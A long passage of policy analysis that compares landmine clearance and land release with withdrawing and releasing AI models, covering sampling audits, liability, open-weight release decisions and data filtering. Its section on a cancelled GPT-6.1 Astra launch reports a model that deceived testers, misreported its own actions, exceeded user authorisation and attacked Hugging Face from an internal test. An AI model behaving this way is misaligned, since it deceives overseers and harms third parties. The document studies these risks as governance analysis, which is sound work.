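Even careful programmes miss explosives. Surveyors may not have spoken to the person who knew about a mine, a detector may not pick it up, or a landslide may have moved it. Ruling out every such case would mean searching land that nobody has suspected, while people went on living beside known minefields. The standard therefore calls for all reasonable effort and allows some residual risk.

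The word "reasonable" can give a government an excuse to stop early, especially when money is short or it wants to announce success. One of the advisory note's own examples of good practice shows how a programme could meet almost any target by lowering its standard. A fictional country is slow to release land containing unexploded munitions, so it reviews its standards and reduces the depth to which deminers must search. The old depth may have been excessive, but the example includes no evidence that the munitions lay near the surface.

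Under the note, insecurity can justify delay, but rough terrain and complicated devices can justify only a lower priority, not stopping. Meeting the standard of "all reasonable effort" does not change a country's treaty obligations. A country that makes no arrangements for explosives found later has not met the standard, however well it searched.

These limits answer part of the objection for mines. The objection is harder to answer for AI, because the developer would normally pay for the search, choose the criteria and judge the result. Villagers can refuse to farm a field they don't trust, but people at risk from a model may not know about the search at all. An outside body should therefore agree the criteria before the search begins, and the developer should publish any later change and the reason for it.

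### Handover and liability

When deminers finish, they give the national authority a file recording where they worked, how deep they searched, what equipment they used and what they found. The file also records accidents and internal and external quality checks, and includes a statement from the community acknowledging the land's final status. An official signs the completion certificate on behalf of the state and does not become personally liable.

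These records matter most when somebody finds a mine later. In another of the note's fictional examples, a mine is found near a community where deminers have worked. The completion report shows that it lay outside the area they had agreed to clear, so they were not at fault. The authority then reviews its criteria for cancelling land, since the mistake may have happened during the survey.

Countries divide responsibility for such finds differently. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* compares four of them:

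| Country | Who is responsible after handover |
|---|---|
| Jordan | The government takes over liability when it formally accepts the land |
| Lebanon | The operator is liable only if an investigation finds misconduct or a failure to follow the process |
| Laos | The operator must clear the land again if an investigation finds that it failed to meet the standard and it still operates |
| Mozambique | The operator remains responsible for its work, subject to national law and its contract |

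Jordan's rule lets operators move on, but it makes the checks before handover especially important. Mozambique's rule gives operators a lasting reason to work carefully, but an operator may have closed by the time someone finds a mine. GICHD also warns that fear of legal claims can make people reluctant to accept land.

Lebanon's approach is probably the best starting point for AI. A developer that carried out an agreed search and kept the evidence would not be at fault merely because a copy turned up later, though it should still have to deal with the copy. Penalizing every late find would give companies a good reason not to look for copies.

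### A completion test for AI

Suppose a company has withdrawn a faulty speech-recognition model from a dictation app with 2 million installations. The table applies the main requirements of land release to that withdrawal.

| Entry | On land | For the speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Boundaries, depth and smallest object | Original and compressed weights in the app and on the company's servers and backups |
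| Search methods | Equipment and procedures | Version reports from the app, file hashes and tests for altered copies |
| Evidence for each class of copy | Separate records for cancelled, reduced and cleared land | Separate results for servers, online installations and offline installations |
| Outside checking | Inspection by the national authority | An auditor who chooses which installations to inspect |
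| Owner of later finds | The state, often through its security or emergency services | A named security manager, with a successor if the company closes |
| Conditions for reopening | New evidence of explosives | One copy on a company server, or three from the same reseller |

The scope of a withdrawal needs something like the depth and smallest object specified in mine clearance. For software, depth is how far the search goes into storage, whether it covers only live servers or also backups, archives and machines that are rarely online. The smallest object is how much a copy can differ from the original and still count as a copy. A search for exact copies can find all of them and still miss thousands of compressed or further-trained versions.

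The company may be able to finish withdrawing one class of copy before another. It can close the server part of the withdrawal once an auditor has scanned every server, but the hospital part stays open if only 70 per cent of hospitals with offline installations have replied. The search doesn't cover copies on private disks, so the final record should list them as a remaining hazard and not count them as removed. In land release, a programme can similarly lift the suspicion of mines from an area that may still contain other munitions.

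A signed statement is weaker evidence than a search. In its settlement with Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to swear that it had deleted the models covered by the order. A sworn statement discourages lying, but it doesn't reveal a copy that everyone has forgotten. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in July 2026, when it shut down every known use of one family of models and found another version six days later.

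### What a clean sample shows

The auditor can't inspect 2 million installations by hand, but a random sample can limit how many copies are likely to remain. Suppose the auditor checks 300 installations and finds none. If a share p of all installations still had the model, the chance of missing it in every one of the 300 would be:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)^300

If p is 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore report, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 1 per cent of installations still have the model. One per cent of 2 million is 20,000, so about 20,000 installations could still have the model even if the auditor finds none in the sample.

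That calculation assumes the check always recognises a copy. The auditor can test this by putting the model on 100 machines and running the check on them. If the check finds 80 of the copies, the upper limit rises to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 per cent, or 25,000 installations.

Larger samples lower the limit but cost more. The table assumes a perfect check costing $20 per installation.

| Installations checked, with no copies found | Most copies likely to remain (95% confidence) | Cost |
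|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 20,000 | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | $60,000 |
| 30,000 | 200 | $600,000 |
| 1,900,000 | 0 | $38m |

Increasing the sample from 300 to 3,000 costs another $54,000 and lowers the limit by 18,000 copies, or $3 per copy. Another tenfold increase would cost $300 per copy. Whether that is reasonable depends on the harm a copy can do. For a model that sometimes mishears an ordinary word, 3,000 checks are probably more than enough, but the larger sample may be justified if the model mishears drug doses. If the check finds only 80 per cent of copies, even inspecting every installation would miss a single remaining copy one time in five.

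The sample must also be random, because customers who volunteer for an inspection are probably more likely to have installed the update. Even a random sample can miss a small but important group. If 10,000 of the installations are offline in hospitals, a sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. The auditor should therefore sample that group separately. If 300 of the hospital installations are checked and all are clean, the group probably contains no more than about 100 copies.

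Finding one copy among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, or more than 31,000 installations. The company should then find out why the update failed on that machine, because the same cause may have affected many others.

### How long mines and shells remain

Even successful clearance programmes can take decades, and old battlefields can remain dangerous for much longer.

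| Place | Fighting or bombing ended | Status by December 2026 | Years |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| France and Belgium, First World War | 1918 | Shells still turning up | 108 so far |
| Laos | 1973 | Clearance continues | 53 so far |
| Falkland Islands | 1982 | Mine-free in 2020 | 38 |
| Mozambique | 1992 | Mine-free in 2015 | 23 |
| Croatia | 1995 | Mine-free in 2026 | 31 |

Belgian disposal teams still collect more than 100 tonnes of First World War munitions in a typical year. In 2014 a shell from that war killed two building workers in Ypres. Farmers and builders in the old battle zones report the munitions they dig up, and specialists collect them, but Belgium does not try to search all its farmland.

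American aircraft dropped more than 2 million tons of bombs on Laos between 1964 and 1973, including about 270 million small bombs from cluster munitions. A common estimate is that up to 30 per cent of these small bombs failed to explode, which would have left about 80 million. The 80 million figure depends on an uncertain failure rate, so it has the same weakness as the early mine counts in Egypt and Kuwait.

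Clearing the Falklands took 38 years for a different reason. Britain fenced the minefields after the 1982 war and didn't begin its main clearance programme until 2009. The islands had few people and plenty of other land, and the mines killed or injured no civilians. The time needed to finish a clearance is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the mines do in the meantime.

Croatia's interior minister announced on February 27, 2026 that deminers had cleared all known minefields, according to a news item carried with ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025). The announcement covers only the minefields that had been identified, and surveys can miss others. Mozambique's surveys had missed most of the hazards that deminers eventually dealt with, so neither country can treat its announcement as proof that no mine remains.

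### Mine casualties and clearance in 2025

*2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, reports that landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. At least 65 countries and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination from antipersonnel mines, compared with at least 57 in Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

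Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602. One of the Monitor's researchers, quoted in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), attributed this to people returning home after the war. Existing mines can become more dangerous because more people walk near them. A forgotten AI model could likewise start causing harm when a company connects it to a new product, even though nobody has made another copy.

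Figures for released land need more care, because they include land that was never physically cleared. Countries in the Mine Ban Convention released 1,114.82 square kilometres in 2024, 80 per cent of it through non-technical survey, according to Landmine Monitor. Only 175.39 square kilometres were physically cleared worldwide in 2024, according to MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025). The cleared area fell by about 7 per cent in 2025, to 162.88 square kilometres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

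*Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report in Teknisk Ukeblad, gives a third figure of 388.3 square kilometres cleared by 22 countries in 2025, down 18 per cent from 2024. That is more than twice the worldwide total for clearance, though it may include some land released by survey. It also implies about 474 square kilometres for 2024, which matches neither of the earlier figures for that year.

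More clearance also doesn't guarantee fewer casualties, which depend on new attacks and on where people live and travel. In 2025 deminers cleared a record area of land contaminated by cluster munitions, but casualties from those weapons rose by nearly 240 per cent to at least 1,063, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026).

New mines can also undo finished clearance work. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Convention, citing national security. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that Finland plans to produce a million mines from 2028.

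### From active search to standing response

Eventually, looking for more hazards becomes less productive than waiting for people to report them. In landmine clearance, the national authority then hands the work to a permanent service, often the police or army, which responds when somebody finds explosives. The advisory note recommends planning this well before the main programme ends and giving the new team access to the programme's records. Without those records, the team might not know that a newly reported mine lies beside an area where deminers found 20 others.

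An AI developer could use its own records to decide when to stop searching. Suppose its search team spent 600 hours last quarter and found three copies, or one per 200 hours. Over the same period, outside reports led to 12 copies and took five hours each to handle. The developer would probably do better to end the routine search and make reporting easier. It should first try a different search method, because the team may have found few copies only because it kept looking in the same places.

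A standing response needs a monitored address for reports, current contacts at hosting sites, and someone authorized to disable a service or warn customers. The developer may also need one secure copy of the withdrawn model to compare with altered versions, which hashes can't identify. The completion record should list that copy as an exception and name the people who can use it. If a regulator has ordered the developer to destroy every copy, an independent body might have to hold one instead, with the regulator's permission.

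An explosive found after clearance does not always mean that the search failed. GICHD sets out checks for a country to make when it receives a report of an explosive. Staff use the national database to find out whether the location is on released land. If it is, they investigate whether deminers followed the required procedure. They also look for other finds nearby and for signs of an unrecorded contaminated area, then decide whether people can keep using the land.

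If the sample could not rule out 20,000 remaining copies of the speech model, finding three in a year from unrelated customers would be unsurprising, and the company could deal with each one separately. Three copies from the same reseller would suggest that the company had missed the reseller's other customers, so it should reopen that part of the search. It should also reopen the search if the model turned out to be more dangerous than the company had believed, even if no new copies appeared.

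### Protecting people from what remains

Removing a hazard is sometimes less useful than protecting people from it. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, some Ukrainian farmers fitted tractors with armour or remote controls so they could work land that might contain mines. On lightly contaminated land, this may let a farmer plant a crop years before a clearance team arrives.

A tractor's armour protects its driver but not people who later walk across the field. A large anti-vehicle mine may destroy a tractor that can survive a small antipersonnel mine. Farming with armoured tractors therefore works best on land where surveyors know roughly what explosives to expect and others can be kept away. Ploughing without an accident can add to the evidence that land is safe to release, but only to the depth the plough reached.

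The AI equivalent is to make likely victims harder to harm. If criminals keep copies of a voice-cloning model, banks can stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. If a model is good at exploiting a particular software flaw, the software's maker can fix it. These measures can protect against many models at once, including ones that nobody has withdrawn. They are especially valuable when an equally capable model is freely available.

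Protection has to reach the people who need it, though, and many owners leave software unpatched for years. Potential victims can do little to prevent some harms. A person can't stop someone else from using an old photograph to make a sexual deepfake, for example, so removing tools and images still matters.

### Whether old models become less dangerous

The batteries in some modern mines run down, while an old shell can corrode and leak chemicals. But a model's weights don't wear out, and an exact copy will give the same answers in 30 years if somebody can still run it. The model can become less dangerous only if the world around it changes.

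The danger from a withdrawn model falls when defences improve. A model that can attack a 2024 version of a program is less useful once most people have installed a fixed version. The danger from the old model may also fall when criminals can get a better one, although this does not reduce the total danger. Some old models will become inconvenient to run as software changes, but a skilled person can usually adapt them.

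Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect. A model that needs several expensive processors today may run on an ordinary computer in a few years, so more people could use it. New software could also make it more capable, for example by letting it search the web or control other programs. A developer should therefore retest an old model with current tools and not rely on the assessment made at release.

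An old model remains a risk if it is good enough for the harmful task. An image generator doesn't need to be the best available to produce a humiliating picture of someone, and thousands of harmful models based on early versions of Stable Diffusion were still online in May 2026. People may prefer an old model if newer ones have stronger safeguards. Dangerous scientific knowledge may stay useful for decades, because the underlying biology or chemistry doesn't change.

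Faults in embedded components can get worse with age. A dictation model trained in 2024 will not recognize the names of drugs introduced in 2030, and it may replace them with similar names from its training data. A hospital may keep the same dictation system for 15 years, so the model's owner can't wait for the hazard to disappear as users move to something better.

A developer could review each withdrawn model once a year, and sooner after a major improvement in hardware or a serious misuse report. The review should test the capability that led to the withdrawal, check whether protections have reached the people at risk, and compare the number of newly found copies with the limit from the original sample. If the harmful capability has become useless, the developer can end its standing response to that hazard. If the model has become easier to misuse, the developer may have to start searching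 again, years after declaring the withdrawal finished.

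## Deciding on a release with the cost of withdrawal in view

A developer determines much of the later cost of withdrawal when it chooses how to release a model. It can't take back published weights, but if it hosts the model or keeps it private, it can still publish the weights later. Economists can value keeping such a choice open, using a method they first developed for decisions about land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

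Two 1974 papers introduced the idea, one by Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest. An owner who leaves the forest standing this year can still turn it into farmland next year, and by then biologists may have found something valuable in it. If the owner clears it now, the discovery comes too late. Waiting is valuable only to the extent that what the owner learns in the meantime improves the decision.

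This invented example has two periods. An AI model earns 10 in each period it is available (the units could be millions of dollars). With probability p, the model has a serious hazard, which the developer discovers at the end of the first period. The hazard costs 100 if the weights are public, but only 10 if the developer can cut off access. In the table, p is 20 per cent.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
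|---|---|---:|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 | 0 |
| Wait one period, then publish if there is no hazard | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Host the model, and shut it down if the hazard appears | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 | 16 |

For any other probability, the values are:

publish now = 20 − 100p

wait = 10 − 10p

host = 20 − 20p

Publishing beats waiting when p is below about 11 per cent. Hosting beats publishing whenever p is above zero, because the example includes no benefit unique to open weights.

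Waiting is worth 8 only if the developer's tests are sure to find the hazard. If they would find it half the time, a model that passes still has an 11 per cent chance of being hazardous. Publishing it would then earn 10 in the remaining period, against an expected cost of about 11, so the developer shouldn't publish and has gained nothing by waiting. In this example, waiting is worth something only if the tests catch more than about 56 per cent of such hazards.

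Sometimes a developer can learn only by going ahead. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. That strengthens the case for some early development, though not necessarily for all of it. Some hazards of open weights likewise appear only when people modify the model. But a public release can't be kept as small as an exploratory well, because anyone who downloads the weights can copy them for everyone else. The nearest equivalent to an exploratory well is to let a few trusted outsiders modify the model before publication, or to have the developer's own staff attack it.

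Few studies have measured how much this kind of value matters in practice. The OECD cites one on Costa Rican forests, which found that it justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the chance to wait and learn was worth more than 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement. For AI, the Costa Rican result is probably the better guide, because nobody has good estimates of the harm. If the hazard in the example cost 1,000 instead of 100, publishing would be better than waiting only when p was below 1 per cent.

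### Benefits of open weights, and the cost of delay

The example leaves out the benefits that only open weights provide, such as keeping sensitive data on one's own machines or studying a model's internals. Suppose these benefits are worth an extra b in each period that the weights are public. The developer could also host the model first and publish the weights in the second period if no hazard had appeared. Publishing immediately would be better than waiting only if b were above 13.3, which is more than the model's ordinary earnings. If p were 1 per cent, b would only have to exceed 0.8. Immediate publication is therefore much easier to justify for the many models that are unlikely to be dangerous than for the few that might be.

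The example also assumes that nothing gets worse while the developer waits. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A state agency might steal the weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign release, while the volunteers who maintain free software may not be able to do any of these.

Commey's illustrative figures give sophisticated attackers an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. The chance that a group still lacks one after t years is:

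chance of having no substitute = e^(−t ÷ average time)

After one year, that is about 39 per cent for the attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to the defenders' abilities. But casual misusers gain almost the full capability, because they would probably not have found a substitute.

These averages are assumptions, not measurements. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and each is best under some assumptions. How often each one is best depends heavily on the range of values Commey allows. The calculation is most useful as a list of things to estimate before a release: how soon each group could get a substitute, how many defenders would use the model, and how many new misusers it would attract.

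### Who has to prove what

In the first example, a developer should publish if p is 5 per cent and wait if it is 20 per cent. Nobody can estimate p for a new model precisely enough to tell these apart, so the decision often depends on what people do when they don't know p.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the free website software Drupal, would let developers publish a model's weights unless a government has clear evidence against doing so. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert accepts that the best argument for restricting open weights is that their release is effectively irreversible, but argues that later decisions still matter. The company that builds a model into a product chooses what data it can reach and which actions need a person's approval, so Buytaert would regulate that company for those choices, much as the law regulates drivers and bars as well as carmakers. A government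 should, in Buytaert's view, block a release only if it would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

This test keeps vague fears from blocking a great deal of useful software. But clear evidence may arrive only after somebody has misused the weights, when it is too late to block their release. A government could get some evidence earlier by requiring developers to fine-tune a model for harmful tasks before publishing it and see how capable it becomes.

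The second condition is also hard to judge, because people abroad may publish something similar. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that even a national ban could reach the sites and cloud companies that most people use to get and run large models. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would avoid them. Past takedowns give this some support, though they also suggest that determined users would keep their copies. MacCarthy accepts that a ban would need help from other countries, especially China.

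AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly against caution. It says that policy should consider how confident people are in a risk estimate as well as the size of the risk, and that keeping the best models closed would leave everyone renting them from a few companies on those companies' terms. Users had already shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, which is good evidence that people want to adapt models for themselves. The article does support outside testing before release and a written record of the decision.

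Its evidence on risk has held up less well. In August 2025 it described the advantage that the best models gave bad actors as negligible. A year later the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By then the company's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high severity. Defenders can use that ability too, but the advantage it gives bad actors is no longer negligible.

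The Centre for Future Generations would require developers to show that a model is safe enough for each degree of openness. Most models could stay fully open. A riskier one might be limited to researchers with checked credentials, as some medical databases are, or placed in a sandbox where people can experiment without downloading the weights. Some future models might not be safe to open at all. Restricted access would preserve much of the research value of open weights, but little of their value to a small business that wants to run a model privately. The proposal also needs common standards. As the Centre points out, Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

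Tse and colleagues want stricter danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. A hosted model can cross a warning threshold and still be fairly safe behind filters and account checks. Once the weights are public, the developer can't add those protections, and one skilled team can remove the built-in safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else. Developers should therefore judge an open model by what a well-resourced team could make it do after further training.

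One proposed scheme sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models can be published, yellow-zone models need restricted or staged release, and red-zone models should be held back. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only defensive measures remain. The scheme also comes with a warning that many small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. It is careful, but it leaves the final threshold to an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences, so two developers could apply it honestly and reach different answers.

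### The argument that open release could save lives

A post on the forum LessWrong, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, makes a case for openness despite a high estimate of harm. Its author guesses that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths would come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 seems to need a chance nearer 0.3 per cent or some much worse pandemics.

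The author weighs this against a chance of about 30 per cent that AI systems will eventually take control from humanity. Open weights let safety researchers outside the big companies examine and retrain capable models, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author thinks these effects probably lower the takeover risk enough to outweigh the deaths, but doesn't advocate release, because the deaths are more certain than the benefit.

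The result depends on a very small change in the probability of an AI takeover. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 1 in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure of its direction. The author acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders build more capable systems, which might raise the risk by the same amount. One commenter objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models, so publishing the largest ones may add little.

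The author would probably oppose open release once models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Models have advanced a great deal since the post was written in 2025, so anyone relying on its conclusion should first check whether they now meet either condition.

### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the last stage. It had planned to launch the model in October, only weeks after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was meant to do harder work with less human help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive in testing than the earlier version and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also fell short in keeping to what users had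 authorised.

This would have been a hosted model, so OpenAI could have released it and switched it off later. But that option mainly helps when the developer is unsure about the hazard. In the invented example, hosting is worth 16 if p is 20 per cent and nothing if the developer already knows the hazard exists.

Cancelling the launch spared OpenAI most of the costs of a withdrawal, since no customer had built anything on the model. The training wasn't wasted either, as *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. The main drawback was probably a delay of several weeks, during which OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra. The news also came just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised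 to switch to Anthropic.

The decision left some of the danger in place. OpenAI still had the model, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, without a public release. GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The cancellation prevented a step backwards, but it doesn't show that the model already on sale was safe.

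Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel but should not have been the one to decide. A company that delays a model loses customers to rivals that may be less careful, so every company has a reason to lower its standards. An outside body could apply the same test to all of them. It would also need the power to test models that companies use only internally. Without that power, it would have missed the July incident.

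### Staged release

A developer that gives a model to a few users first can learn something while most of the risk is still avoidable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after announcing GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. Z.ai had already acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used them.

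Tse and colleagues present this as an example of good practice, but Z.ai helped to write their framework. Two weeks of early access is also very short. In Commey's model, early access gives defenders a head start only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the average defender needs a month to install it, a two-week window gives them a head start about 36 per cent of the time, and a three-month window about 89 per cent.

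A stage also has to be able to end in a decision not to continue. If the developer will publish on a fixed date whatever the partners find, early access helps those partners but doesn't preserve the choice of whether to release. Before the first stage, the developer should write down which results would make it delay or cancel the next one.

### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain biology documents, to keep the second group from learning things that could help someone make a biological weapon.

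Their filter worked in two steps. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as names of pathogens. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed this step. A small language model then screened the rest to select which to remove. Both steps together took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. At $3 per processor per hour, that would cost less than $9,000. One version skipped the second step and removed every document the program had flagged.

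The filtered models did poorly on questions about the dangerous topics but did as well as before on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtering still worked as a safeguard after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the 550 billion used to train each model, and a well-funded group could use more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a web search. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. It is still uncertain whether the method works as well on much larger models.

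Even an imperfect filter can change the decision. The LessWrong author guesses that filtering might reduce the biological risk by a factor of two or three. If it halved p from 20 to 10 per cent in the invented example, publishing now would be worth 10, slightly more than the 9 for waiting, but hosting would still be better than either.

### Mines that destroy themselves

Governments have tried to limit the later cost of mines by regulating their design. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1996, requires that no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

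Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines over a square kilometre. If they only just meet the standard, 1,000 still work after 30 days and ten after 120. The deactivations would prevent many injuries, but deminers might still have to search the whole square kilometre for the last ten. At $4 per square metre, the search would cost $4 million, or $400,000 for each working mine. It would cost the same if all 10,000 were still active. A mine that has deactivated itself still contains explosive, and a deminer can't tell from a detector's signal that it no longer works.

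The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 goes further by banning the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. A complete ban is easier to check than a failure rate, but it binds only the states that stay in it. UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* reports that Ukraine claims it can suspend some of its obligations while it is at war. Landmine Monitor's researchers dispute this.

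For a hosted model, the equivalent of a self-destructing mine is an access key that expires, as suggested earlier for agents. Each renewal would also update the developer's list of people to contact in a withdrawal. A component inside a product can also have an end date, but it needs a safe fallback. Hospital staff could go back to typing when a dictation system expires, for example, but a car's braking software must not simply stop.

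Downloaded weights do not expire on their own. Tse and colleagues describe proposals to encrypt a model so that it runs only with an authorised key, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. If a user can save the decrypted weights even once, that copy will still work after the key expires. For now, expiry dates are useful only for models whose weights users never receive.

### Records to make before release

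Amended Protocol II also requires armies to record where they lay mines, though armies often lose these records. A developer can make equivalent records with little effort before release. It should keep a hash of every published file, the test results, the licence, a list of known recipients and a tested method, such as a watermark, for recognising altered copies.

The record should also state why the developer chose to release the model and what evidence would change its mind. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training, the tools it can use or how people access it. Without the earlier results, the developer couldn't tell whether the risk had grown. An outside body should hold a copy of the record, because a company can lose its records or go out of business.

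### Who pays for a withdrawal

A developer that doesn't pay for the harm may prefer the wrong kind of release. Return to the invented example, with p at 20 per cent, and suppose the developer keeps all the earnings but bears only a tenth of the harm:

publish now = 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 18

host = 18 − 0.2 × 1 = 17.8

The developer does slightly better by publishing the weights, but publishing is worth nothing to society as a whole, while hosting is worth 16. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would choose to host.

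Armies rarely pay for mine clearance, and many programmes depend on foreign donors. The United States, one of the largest donors, froze its funding across the sector in 2025. Programmes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe have shut down, according to UN News, and international support for victims has fallen by 23 per cent. The mines remain dangerous after funding stops. The withdrawal of an AI capability could also end halfway through for lack of money if it depends on a company's goodwill or one foundation's grants.

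Making developers liable would give them a reason to think about withdrawal before release. But as AI Frontiers argues, uncertain liability is much harder on open developers, who can't control what strangers do with their models. A small developer might stop publishing harmless models for fear of a lawsuit. Buytaert's rule suggests a fairer division of liability, in which the developer would answer for its testing and decision to publish, the product's maker for how it used the model, and a criminal for deliberate misuse. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model to do harm, so a developer can't yet predict what it would owe.

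Liability is also of little use if the developer has no money. Insurance or a deposit could secure the money in advance. In the earlier hypothetical example, withdrawal cost $22 million. If there were a 10 per cent chance of needing it, an insurer would expect to pay out $2.2 million and would charge somewhat more. A refundable deposit of $22 million would cost the developer about $1.1 million a year in lost interest at 5 per cent. Before they start mining, coal companies in the United States must post a similar bond to pay for restoring the land.

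Either charge would be several times the $0.2 million cost of publication in that example, so applying it to every model could prevent many useful releases. It would make more sense for the few models that test near a danger threshold. The insurer could also charge less for a model with filtered training data, good records and a rehearsed shutdown. But the harm from copies that nobody reaches could be far larger than any deposit, and insurers have no history of such losses to base a price on.

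A model can also outlive the company that made it. Suppose a company that runs AI companions goes bankrupt while many people still pay for the service. To recover their money, its creditors would probably rather sell the model than see it switched off. The buyer may not want to take on the old company's promises to monitor the model, answer reports or keep a fault from returning. A regulator could make those duties a condition of any sale and keep the deposit in a separate account that creditors can't reach. If nobody buys a hosted model, it will stop when the server bills go unpaid. Published weights will stay in circulation, but there may be nobody left to respond to warnings about them.
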